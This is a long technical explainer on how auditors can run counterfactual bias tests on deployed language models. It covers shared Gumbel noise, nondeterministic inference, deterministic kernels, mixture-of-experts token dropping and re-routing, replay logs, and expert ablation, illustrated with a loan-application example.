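An auditor can attribute a changed result to the edit only if nothing else differed between the two runs. But in a deployed language model, the software picks tokens at random, and the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. The server also processes other customers' requests at the same time, which can affect the computation. Some systems skip tokens to save work, and they may skip different ones in each run.

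### Giving both runs the same luck

An auditor can remove the random draws by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. But customers usually get answers sampled at a higher temperature, so the auditor would be testing a different system. The auditor can instead keep the random draws and use the same random numbers in both runs.

The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible. For each token v in the vocabulary, the software draws a number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into a noise value g = −ln(−ln u). If p is the model's probability for v, the software picks the token with the largest score:

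score = ln p + g

This selects each token with its correct probability. The score equals −ln(t), where t = (−ln u) / p, so the largest score belongs to the smallest t. The quantity −ln u is distributed like a random waiting time with an average of 1, and dividing it by p gives the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. Among several such events, each happens first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates add up to 1, so token v has the largest score with probability p.

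All the randomness is now in the noise, which the auditor can keep while changing the input. Suppose a model must answer "approve", "reject" or "refer" (to a human), and one draw of the noise gives these scores:

| Token | Probability, Anna | Probability, Aisha | Noise | Score, Anna | Score, Aisha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.49 | −0.72 |
| reject | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.70 | −0.42 |
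| refer | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.91 | −1.91 |

The model approved Anna and rejected Aisha. The noise was the same for both, so the name caused the difference. If the noise for "approve" had been 1.0, the model would have approved both.

Over many draws, the two applications get different answers 12% of the time with shared noise and 64% with independent noise. The 64% figure is nearly useless, because two independent runs of Anna's own application would differ 62% of the time. With shared noise, identical inputs always give identical answers. Shared noise also provides counterfactual stability, which means that a new token can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. Here, changing Anna to Aisha therefore never turns a rejection into an approval.

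For a one-word answer, an auditor who can read the probabilities can compare 0.5 with 0.4 directly. Shared noise is more useful when the model writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it decides.

### Why the same seed may not be enough

Software produces its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and moves to the next number with each draw. Suppose an auditor edits the fifth sentence of a model's reasoning and restarts generation there with the original seed. The random numbers that first chose the opening word of the reasoning will now choose the first word after the edit. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Benz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by storing the state of the random number generator at every position. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) computes the random numbers from a key made up of the run, the step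 and the repetition, so they never depend on the text. With either method, if the edited answer becomes one token longer, each later word gets the random numbers that originally chose its neighbour.

The method also needs a common vocabulary, because each noise value belongs to a vocabulary entry. Two runs of one model always share a vocabulary, but a developer comparing a subword model with a byte-level one can't match their entries. The subword model may write "approve" in a single draw, while the byte-level model needs seven. Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, suggest converting both models to character-level ones, but warn that the available conversions are approximate and might change which model performs better.

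### How much shared noise helps

Chatzi and colleagues replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions and let two models of about 8 billion parameters rewrite the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original with shared noise than with fresh noise at every setting they tried, but it didn't stay identical. When they renamed the heroine of a story from Lyra to Maeve, the next few lines were the same, but then the plot changed.

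The researchers also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama 3 8B write census records for 114 fictional people, then changed the sex in each record and regenerated what followed. Income stayed the same or fell for most men who were changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women who were changed to men. Men and women had equal median incomes in the original records, so comparing the medians would not have shown this.

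Benz and colleagues measured the saving in samples when comparing two models. The variance of a difference between two scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Shared noise helps if it makes the two models tend to succeed and fail together, which raises the covariance. With shared noise, a comparison of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions needed 40% fewer samples for the same error. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones. An audit that changes one name in the input should be closer to the comparison of similar models, since it uses the same model in both runs.

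If nobody stored the noise, an auditor can reconstruct it approximately. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) drew noise at random from the values that would have produced the observed text. They used this method to test an edit to GPT2-XL that changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Replaying unrelated Wikipedia sentences through the edited model changed them by about 10 to 15%, measured by edit distance. Many different noise values could have produced the same text, so an auditor should repeat the test with several draws.

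Different samplers can produce the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel method always makes the token first observed more likely to appear again. The choice of sampler can therefore change whether a particular applicant would have been approved under another name, though it doesn't change the average effect of a name on approvals. Assuming the Gumbel method is easier to defend when the deployed system samples this way, as PyTorch's default sampler does according to Benz and colleagues.

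Another common sampler lines the tokens up between 0 and 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a single random number lands. A small change in the probability of a token near the start shifts every later boundary. Mahale simulated pairs of distributions whose sampled tokens could match at most 82% of the time. With this sampler and a shared random number, they matched between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on vocabulary size and the shape of the distributions.

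### When a shared-noise result misleads

The choice between shared and fresh noise can change the conclusion when the model is an agent, meaning it takes several steps and uses tools. Mahale simulated an agent with four steps. One step retrieves a record, the last step acts on it correctly nine times out of ten, and the other two have no influence. With fresh noise, repeating the useless first step appeared to have exactly the same effect as repeating the retrieval, because the retrieval then ran again with a new random result. With shared noise, the useless steps had an effect of zero.

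However, the retrieval also had zero effect in the one run out of ten where the last step did the opposite of what the record indicated, because the retrieval's direct influence on the outcome and its influence through the last step cancelled out. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a zero effect in a single run that a step was irrelevant.

Shared noise also doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed the answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical bias this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same method found clear gender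 bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it can detect real effects.

### The order of additions

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which Qwen3-235B-A22B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

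Results can differ between runs because of rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds 1004 down each time. It calculates 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of additions still affects the result. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the programs that run on the chips, called kernels, split long sums differently depending on the batch size. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a customer can't control the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

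Rounding errors are tiny, so they usually change which token the model picks only when the top two are almost tied. Every later token then depends on the new one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer. Changing the number or type of chips can have the same effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software that computes attention and got different text on 39 to 55% of prompts. The model's decision may stay the same when the wording changes, so an auditor should count changed decisions separately from changed texts.

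Caching can introduce a difference even when the server is otherwise idle. Anna's and Aisha's applications share all the text before the name, so a server may reuse the keys and values it stored for that text in the first run when it processes the second. Some attention kernels add up stored and newly computed values separately, which changes the order of additions.

### What exact repetition costs

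Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by using batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software.

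By 2026, common serving software offered this as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in SGLang built on the Thinking Machines kernels. vLLM's documentation page *Batch invariance* describes a single setting that turns the feature on. It originally required recent NVIDIA data-centre chips, but now also works on older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. An auditor should still test it by running one prompt in batches of different sizes. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's first version of the feature on several small models, and none passed.

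Making one customer's request repeatable can also slow down other customers' requests. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran 11 requests together, and only one needed a repeatable answer. Throughput fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Their alternative generates text with the fast kernels, checks it with a computation in a fixed order, and repairs any token that differs. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking by doing it only where the top candidates for the next token have close scores.

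An auditor who has the model's weights can avoid most of this variation by running one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model run this way with a fixed seed replays exactly. The 60% slowdown from deterministic computation is also tolerable for an audit of a few thousand applications, but it is a bigger problem for incident investigations. If the original answer came from the fast kernels, a deterministic rerun may give the same answer every time and still not reproduce the incident. To guarantee an exact replay, the provider would have to pay for deterministic computation before anyone knew which requests would matter.

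### Tokens that don't fit

Some systems leave out part of the computation altogether, which can change the result by much more than rounding. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. If too many tokens choose the same expert, the chip that hosts it slows down the whole batch. Some systems therefore limit the number of places:

places per expert = capacity factor × tokens × experts per token / number of experts

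With 64 tokens, 8 experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process 1.25 × 64 × 1 / 8 = 10 tokens. If the router sends 13 tokens to one expert, that expert skips 3 of them. The skipped tokens' vectors continue to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

The 64 tokens can come from several customers. If the expert accepts tokens in order and the auditor's come last, all 3 skipped tokens may be the auditor's. In the next run, with different tokens from other customers, only 9 tokens might go to that expert, and it would skip none. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) showed that an attacker can exploit this dependence on other customers' tokens. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) compares rules for choosing which tokens to drop. Dropping those with the lowest router scores removes the dependence on order, but another customer's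 higher-scoring token can still displace one of the auditor's.

Expert capacity limits can also distort a comparison when the auditor's request is alone in the batch. In *OpenMoE* (2024), once earlier tokens have filled an expert, it drops later ones. If "Aisha" takes up three tokens and "Sarah" one, the two extra tokens may fill an expert's last places, causing it to drop a later word about income. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that about 15% of tokens were commonly dropped with 16 to 32 experts. With hundreds of experts that each select their own tokens, the rate exceeded 40% in some layers.

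Dropless models process every token, however uneven the load. DeepSeek-V3 is an open dropless model, and its developers reported dropping no tokens in training or in use. Qwen3-235B-A22B also appears to run without dropping in vLLM, since its 1,000 identical answers would be unlikely if other requests could displace its tokens. OpenMoE, an older open model, does drop tokens. The serving software can add or remove a capacity limit, so an auditor can't tell from the model's name alone whether tokens will be dropped. An auditor of an open model can look for a capacity setting in the serving code, but an outside auditor of a closed model has to ask the provider.

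### Other ways a system discards tokens

Long texts fill the memory that holds keys and values, so some serving systems delete entries. A common rule keeps the most recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. Suppose the system has room for 100 tokens, and the "no" in "no debts" ranks 100th in Anna's application. If changing the name to Aisha shifts slightly more attention to another word, "no" falls to 101st place and the system deletes it, so later tokens can't attend to it.

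Token pruning removes low-ranking tokens from the later layers while the model processes the prompt. If the system keeps a fixed number of tokens, a name that splits into more tokens can displace other words. In layer skipping, a small router scores each token, and only the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top half, pass through a given layer. Raising one token's score above the cut-off then pushes another below it. A fixed threshold avoids this competition, but an edit can still move a token's score across the threshold.

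These changes are part of the name's effect on the deployed system, so an auditor shouldn't simply disable the feature and ignore them. Running the edited application twice, once normally and once with the original run's selection of retained tokens, helps show how much of the effect came from the changed selection. Similar controls already exist for experts. *AgentReplay* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software can load and enforce recorded expert assignments. The second run is only a diagnostic, because the system may rarely make the forced selection itself.

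### What to log for a replay

The simplest way to replay a case is to play back recorded responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each response from a model or tool under a fingerprint of the request and returns it when the same request recurs. This reproduces an incident without calling the model, but it can't show what the model would have done with a different input. *Chronicle* (2026) reruns chosen steps and takes the others from the record. In its benchmark of six recorded failures, full playback gave the same result in all 20 repetitions.

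Once an edit changes an agent's behaviour, the agent may make a tool request that isn't in the log. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for unmatched requests, and for resetting any simulated data that the agent can modify. The tools also need labels showing which ones have real effects, because if the original agent issued a refund, the replay must not issue another.

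Combining the requirements of Mahale and Verma with the sources of variation above gives roughly this record:

| What to record | What it allows the auditor to do |
|---|---|
| Input tokens, model version and sampling settings | Start from the same case |
| A noise key for every sampled token | Repeat the random draws after an edit |
| Chip type, software versions, batch and cache use | Separate rounding effects from the edit |
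| Expert assignments and skipped or evicted tokens | Restore the same computation |
| Tool responses, with the time of each | Hold outside data fixed |
| The rule that turned the output into a decision | Apply the same criterion to both runs |

Most of these entries are small. Mahale notes that noise keys add no overhead if developers include them in the design, but that nobody can add them afterwards. The largest entry is the full probability distribution at each step, which would let an auditor match the two runs as closely as mathematically possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per probability, a 1,000-token answer would need 200 megabytes. Without these distributions, the auditor can still estimate effects, but less precisely.

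The provider writes the log, so an auditor may also want to verify it. *DiFR* (2025) recreates the Gumbel noise from a shared seed, recomputes the answer with a reference copy of the model and measures how much the provider's tokens differ from the recomputed ones. It tests whether this comparison can reveal a wrong seed, a slightly higher temperature or a compressed version of the model.

Before editing anything, the auditor should replay the original case several times and measure how often the result matches the recorded one. Mahale's rule is not to report any effect smaller than the variation between these unedited replays.

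## Does mixture-of-experts routing help or hinder interventions?

An auditor can remove the experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model one at a time, which would be convenient if each expert had a single recognisable job. But a patch can also change which experts the model uses, even in a dropless model with no capacity limits. The auditor then has to decide whether to count that change as part of the patch's effect.

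### How the router chooses

In an MoE layer, the experts take the place of the single MLP. For a token's vector x, the layer computes its output in four steps:

1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix W to get one score per expert: s = Wx.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set T.
3. It turns their scores into weights: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the experts j in T.
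4. The layer adds up the weighted outputs of the chosen experts: y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x).

If three experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 and k = 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the third doesn't run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several of the studies below use, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and 8 experts run per token in each layer.

Some models calculate the weights differently. OLMoE, a smaller open model, divides by the sum over all experts, including the unselected ones. The weights in the example would then be 0.67 and 0.24, which add up to 0.91 instead of 1. This difference matters when an auditor removes an expert.

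### Should the router choose again after a patch?

Suppose a layer has two experts and its router picks the one with the higher score. In the run on Aisha's loan application, expert 1 scores 2.0 and expert 2 scores 1.9, so the router picks expert 1. The auditor then replaces a vector computed before the routing step with the corresponding vector from Anna's run, which raises expert 2's score to 2.1. The auditor can let the router choose again, in which case it picks expert 2, or force it to keep expert 1.

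Let Y(v, R) be the model's output when the patched position holds the vector v and the tokens go to the experts R. With v′ for the patched-in vector and R′ for the experts the router would then choose, the two possible results are:

total effect = Y(v′, R′) − Y(v, R)

direct effect with routing held fixed = Y(v′, R) − Y(v, R)

Suppose expert 1 originally adds 1.0 to the logit difference between "approve" and "reject". A patch then switches the router to expert 2, which adds 2.5, whereas expert 1 would have added 1.1. If nothing else changes, the total effect of the patch is 1.5, and the direct effect, with expert 1 kept in place, is 0.1. The remaining 1.4 comes from the change of expert.

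The total effect measures what the deployed system would do with the patched vector, since its router always chooses experts again. The direct effect helps locate a mechanism because it excludes influence that passes through the router. But it can fail the in-distribution condition, because it combines a new vector with experts the model would not have chosen for it. In the example, expert 1 lost by only 0.1, so the combination is probably close to normal. If the second score had risen to 8, expert 1 might be processing a kind of vector it never received in training.

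An auditor can't assume that routes rarely change. In *RouteVerify* (2026), patching router scores from one example into another changed the chosen experts in 49 to 63 of 64 cases, depending on the model. The study also patched runs with their own values, which leaves the output unchanged if the software works correctly.

A changed route doesn't always matter, though. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026) inserted recorded routing differences into three models. The differences had a real but limited effect, which depended largely on the size of the disturbance. An auditor can therefore see from the log of expert assignments that a route changed, but needs an intervention to find out whether the change affected the decision.

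### Splitting an effect into computation and routing

Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, separated the two with four runs of OLMoE. The disturbance was a simulated compression of the stored keys and values to 4 bits each, which adds small errors to the computation and sometimes changes the chosen experts. Gu combined the original and compressed computations with the routes from each and measured the extra prediction loss, in nats per token:

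| | Route from the original run | Route from the compressed run |
|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Compressed computation | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

Changing the route adds 0.0092 nats of damage with the original computation and 0.0175 with the compressed one, so an auditor cannot subtract a fixed share of the damage for routing. With the compressed computation, routing accounted for 23% of the damage in this run and an average of 31% in five others.

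"Holding the route fixed" also has more than one meaning. Gu fixed both the choice of experts and their routing weights, while Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, fixed only the choice of experts and let their routing weights vary with the input. Auditors need to report which version they used.

Gu also tested whether the scores could replace the extra runs. The margin between the lowest chosen score and the highest unchosen one helped predict which tokens would switch experts (an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance), but not whether a switch would make the model's output worse (0.49). An auditor can use the margin to find cases where routing may change, but must run the model to measure the effect.

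An auditor can sometimes patch a layer without changing which experts its router chooses. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) splits each vector into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that the router's matrix W maps to zero. With 128 experts and vectors of 2,048 numbers, at most 128 dimensions can affect the scores. A patch confined to the other dimensions of the router's input leaves that layer's choice of experts unchanged. The experts still receive the patched part, so the model's output and the routing in later layers can change.

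### Why gradients miss a change of expert

Attribution patching, which uses a gradient to approximate the effects of thousands of individual patches, works badly when a patch changes which expert runs. In the two-expert example, raising the second score from 1.9 to 1.99 doesn't change the output, because expert 2 still doesn't run. The output jumps at 2.0 and stays constant above it. The gradient with respect to that score is zero on both sides of the jump, so attribution patching estimates that the score has no effect.

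Taking more gradients along the way doesn't solve this. If f(t) is the output as the patch goes from absent (t = 0) to complete (t = 1), then

f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps

Gradients can estimate only the integral. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. On 24 multiple-choice questions, they replaced one active expert in each of two or three layers and measured the change in the logit difference between two answers. They compared it with an estimate from Zhang and Wang's five-step correction, which uses gradients and curvature:

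| Average size, in logits | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect, later routers free | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Error of the estimate, later routers free | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Error of the estimate, later choices fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Gap between the free and fixed effects | 0.058 | 0.123 |

The estimate was almost perfect when later routing choices were fixed, but when the routers were free to change them, its error was nearly as large as the gap between the free and fixed effects. This suggests the method was estimating the direct effect, even though it recalculated the routes at every step. Using twenty steps instead of five barely changed the error.

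Effects with fixed routing were on average 91% as large as those with free routing in Qwen3.6, and 93% as large in Gemma4. Routing made more difference to individual interventions, where the fixed and free results differed by about half the size of a typical effect in Qwen3.6 and a third in Gemma4.

Xu and colleagues added an estimate of the expert switches, which cut the error by 22 to 63% across two models and three sets of questions. The estimate currently takes more compute than running the edited model, so real patches are the better option.

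Nguyen found the same weakness in Integrated Gradients, a method that fades the input in from a blank one in steps and adds up the gradients along the way. The contributions should sum to the total change in output. In OLMoE with 200 steps, the sum was off by a median of 47% with free routing and 17% with fixed routing. With free routing, going from 20 to 50 steps increased the median error from 56% to 121%. The ranking of the input tokens was still useful, since deleting tokens in that order worked better than deleting them in a random order for 91% of the outputs tested. Gradients can therefore help an auditor decide what to test first in an MoE model, but they can't measure the size of the effect.

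### What replaces a removed expert?

Removing an expert also has several meanings. Suppose a layer chooses three experts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that at full weight they would change the logit difference by +2, +1 and −1. Together they add 1.1. A fourth expert, just below the cut-off, has a score worth 0.1 on the same scale and would add +2 at full weight. The auditor removes the first expert:

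| Rule | New weights | Layer's contribution | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set its output to zero and keep the other weights | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Renormalise the remaining weights to add up to 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Block it and let the router choose a replacement | 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The first rule measures what the expert contributed, but it leaves the layer with only half of its usual total weight. The second restores the total by strengthening the other experts, so their contributions change too. The third shows what would happen if the expert were unavailable in the deployed system. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) edits the scores before the model calculates the weights, to avoid destabilising the weighted sum. It also notes that switching an expert off is a milder intervention than forcing one on, because many other experts can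 replace the one removed, while a forced expert takes one of only a few places.

The rule for weighting the chosen experts can determine whether an experiment works. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) recorded which experts process the colon in clock times, then forced the model to use those experts for the colon in computer code. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the generated characters. The same method failed in OLMoE, where it raised the total weight of the chosen experts from about 0.4 to 0.98. When they kept the total at its normal level, digits rose from 4% to 28%.

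Gu changed only the weighting rule in fixed copies of OLMoE and Qwen3. Routing changes did 7 to 10 times as much damage without renormalisation. Each model had been trained with only one rule, so switching to the other put it in an unfamiliar state. This supports using the rule a model was trained with, unless the rule itself is being tested.

### Router statistics don't predict what removal does

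An auditor with thousands of experts to check might start with those the router uses most. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether this works in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to prune: how often the router chooses an expert, the expert's average weight when chosen, and the average size and variability of its activations.

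For each statistic, they examined five layers per model and 200 token positions per layer. At each position, they ranked the active experts by that statistic, set the top one's output to zero and measured the increase in loss. They then did the same for the bottom one. If the statistic identifies important experts, removing the top one should increase the loss more.

None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic showed a reliable difference. The average difference was always less than 0.23 of its standard deviation. The router's weight for the particular token reliably predicted the damage in only one of the layers tested, OLMoE's last. Each test used 200 positions, so small effects could still exist.

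The likely reason is redundancy. Engmann and colleagues removed several experts at once in six OLMoE layers. Removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats in five of these layers and by 0.43 nats in the last layer. The median increase in the last layer was below 0.02 nats, but at the worst 5% of positions the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, enough to divide the probability of the correct token by about 14.

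An expert can look dispensable when the effect of removing it is averaged over ordinary text, even if a few tokens depend on it heavily. For a loan audit, the relevant test is to remove the expert while the model processes loan applications, and to look at the distribution of the resulting changes as well as the mean.

### The case for experts as natural units

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a whole expert is a good unit of analysis. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and code elements. Single neurons inside experts identified these concepts better than single neurons in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The advantage grew as models activated a smaller share of their experts. The test somewhat favours mixture-of-experts models, because it picks the best expert for each concept and counts only the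 tokens that reached that expert.

The researchers then had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the passages where each contributed most. A second model used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate each expert, usually with an F1 score above 0.8 (F1 combines the share of flagged passages that were correct with the share of activating passages that were found). One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In 80% of cases, prompts written for other experts did not activate the expert under test.

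Removing an expert can also have a specific effect. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a small model with 1,024 very simple experts in each of its 8 layers. Each expert responds to one direction in the vector space and writes along another. The router places tokens and experts in a shared space and selects the experts closest in angle to each token, so an expert's position gives a clue to its function.

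With the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", setting the strongest expert in one layer to zero lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was the study's largest reported effect from removing a single expert. Blocking an expert associated with time lowered the probability of time-related words by 34%, and blocking one associated with places lowered that of geographic words by 23%. Blocking two others, for numbers and for connecting words, had almost no effect because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts.

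Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control. The model uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a random one would usually have been inactive. Blocking a different active expert would test more directly whether the effect is specific. Rewriting the geographic expert's output is better evidence because it lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

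### The case that specialisation is spread out

Even in that model, whose experts were designed to be simple, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15% of experts to be clear specialists and classed 65% as moderately mixed. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that experts normally handle several topics each, because text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts. Unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference, since they rarely occur together. Training also rewards routers for spreading tokens evenly, which separates related tokens when a batch contains few topics.

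To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that describe an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a list of tens of thousands. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning, using about 50 clusters. An expert with a single topic would have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 17 clusters. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For example, one expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

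RouterInterp combines up to 45 such features per expert into a written explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. On gpt-oss-20b, these predictions had an F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.38 for the method of Herbst and colleagues and 0.30 for a list of each expert's most common tokens. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.60, 0.31 and 0.34, in the same order.

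These numbers don't directly contradict the scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, because the tests differ. Half the passages in their test were active, so a judge who always answered "active" would score 0.67. In the RouterInterp test, only 15% were active, and the same judge would score 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also chose passages where an expert contributed most strongly, while Lasy and colleagues tried to explain all of an expert's functions, which may include one dominant function and many minor ones.

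Ablating an expert removes its minor functions along with its main one. If an expert processes Muslim names and also some terms for debt, removing it changes how the model handles both, and the auditor can't attribute a changed loan decision to the name. The ablation then fails the isolation condition, even if the expert's label is accurate. As with other components, patching in the expert's output from a matched application is safer than removing the expert.

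Redundancy is a second difficulty, because removing one expert may have little effect if others can do the same job. Athmaram and colleagues built a path through Qwen3's layers from the experts to which religious words were most often routed. Forcing neutral prompts along this path made religious words 7 times as probable as forcing them along a random path, though the generated text barely changed. But removing one of these experts when the router had selected it without forcing caused no reliable loss specific to religion. Part of the forcing effect came from unusually high weights, since the forced experts had a weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a typical top choice. At a weight of 0.42, the religious expert still tripled the probability of religious words.

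The evidence supports searching experts first, but not treating each expert as a unit with a single meaning. Combinations of experts across layers, or paths, may be better units, as *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* argues, but Athmaram and colleagues tested only the effect of forcing a path, not of removing one.

### Giving each expert its own outputs

In a standard MoE layer, every chosen expert can write to every coordinate of the output, so their contributions overlap. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert its own coordinates. In the paper's language model, each layer has 768 experts and uses 38 per token. Every expert receives the full vector of 768 numbers but contributes only one number to the output, always at the same coordinate.

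An auditor can then remove exactly one expert's contribution by setting one coordinate of the layer's output to zero, without changing the other experts' weights. The separation lasts only until attention and later layers mix the coordinates again. The router still makes a discrete choice among experts, so auditors still have to account for re-routing.

To measure how interpretable the coordinates are, a language model described each one from passages where it was strongly active and rated how well the description fitted new passages. The researchers corrected this rating, r, by the rating q that a description borrowed from another coordinate received:

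specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

They trained two models of each type on 10 billion tokens and measured specificity in one of each:

| | Dense | Separate coordinates | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 104 | 274 | 364 |
| Computation per token, relative to dense | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Prediction loss in nats (lower is better) | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.220 |
| Specificity of coordinates | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |

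The new design predicted text slightly better than the dense model but clearly worse than the standard MoE. The gap of 0.197 nats means the standard MoE gave the correct token about 22% more probability on average, which its extra parameters and computation may partly explain. The standard MoE's coordinates were no more specific than arbitrary directions in the same space, so routing alone didn't make the outputs interpretable.

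Mankash and colleagues also traced one prediction. After "A right angle is 90", the model gave "degrees" a probability of 71.5%. The researchers then zeroed four coordinates whose labels related to numbers and measurement, which lowered the logit of "degrees" by 1.79. When they zeroed other active coordinates from the same layers, the drop was below 0.15 in 95% of 1,000 comparisons. But zeroing the four coordinates lowered the probability only to 67.0%. It would have fallen to about 30% if the other logits had stayed the same, so the logits of competing words must have fallen too. Relative to those words, the logit of "degrees" fell by only about 0.2, so the 1.79 drop greatly overstated the effect on the model's choice.

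### How far the results extend to frontier models

Most of these experiments used small or mid-sized models. The larger of the two models that Xu and colleagues tested has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Ternovtsii and Bilak's model has at most 84 million, and Mankash and colleagues' has 274 million. Herbst and colleagues left out the largest open MoE models, such as DeepSeek-V3, because they didn't have enough memory.

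At any model size, a router with a hard top-k choice can produce jumps that gradients miss, and an audit has to specify what happens to the route and the remaining weights. But the size of these effects in small models may not carry over to larger ones, because it already varies widely among small models. When Athmaram and colleagues forced religious paths in four models, religious words became 7.1 times as probable as on a random path in Qwen3 but only 0.2 times as probable in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

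It is also unclear whether experts become easier or harder to interpret as models grow. Herbst and colleagues expect experts to become cleaner as models activate a smaller share of them. Ternovtsii and Bilak caution that more complex experts than the ones they studied could mix more functions. Engmann and colleagues tested only models with high redundancy, so router statistics might be more informative in models with fewer, larger experts.

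Developers with access to a frontier model's weights can directly measure how much re-routing matters by repeating each patch with the original experts held fixed. This adds one forward pass per patch.

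## Can an auditor edit a model that keeps its memory in a recurrent state?

Attention stores a separate key and value for each earlier token, so an auditor can find the entries for "Aisha" and change them. A recurrent layer merges all earlier tokens into one block of numbers, called its state, which it updates with each new token. The auditor can easily copy or overwrite the whole state, but it is harder to separate the name's contribution from the rest.

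Developers use recurrent layers to process long texts more efficiently. A transformer's key-value cache grows with every token, while a recurrent state is the same size after 200 tokens as after 200,000. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes this as a trade-off in compression. Attention is effective but inefficient because it doesn't compress the context at all, while a recurrent model is efficient but can only use what its state has kept.

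### Subtracting a name from the state

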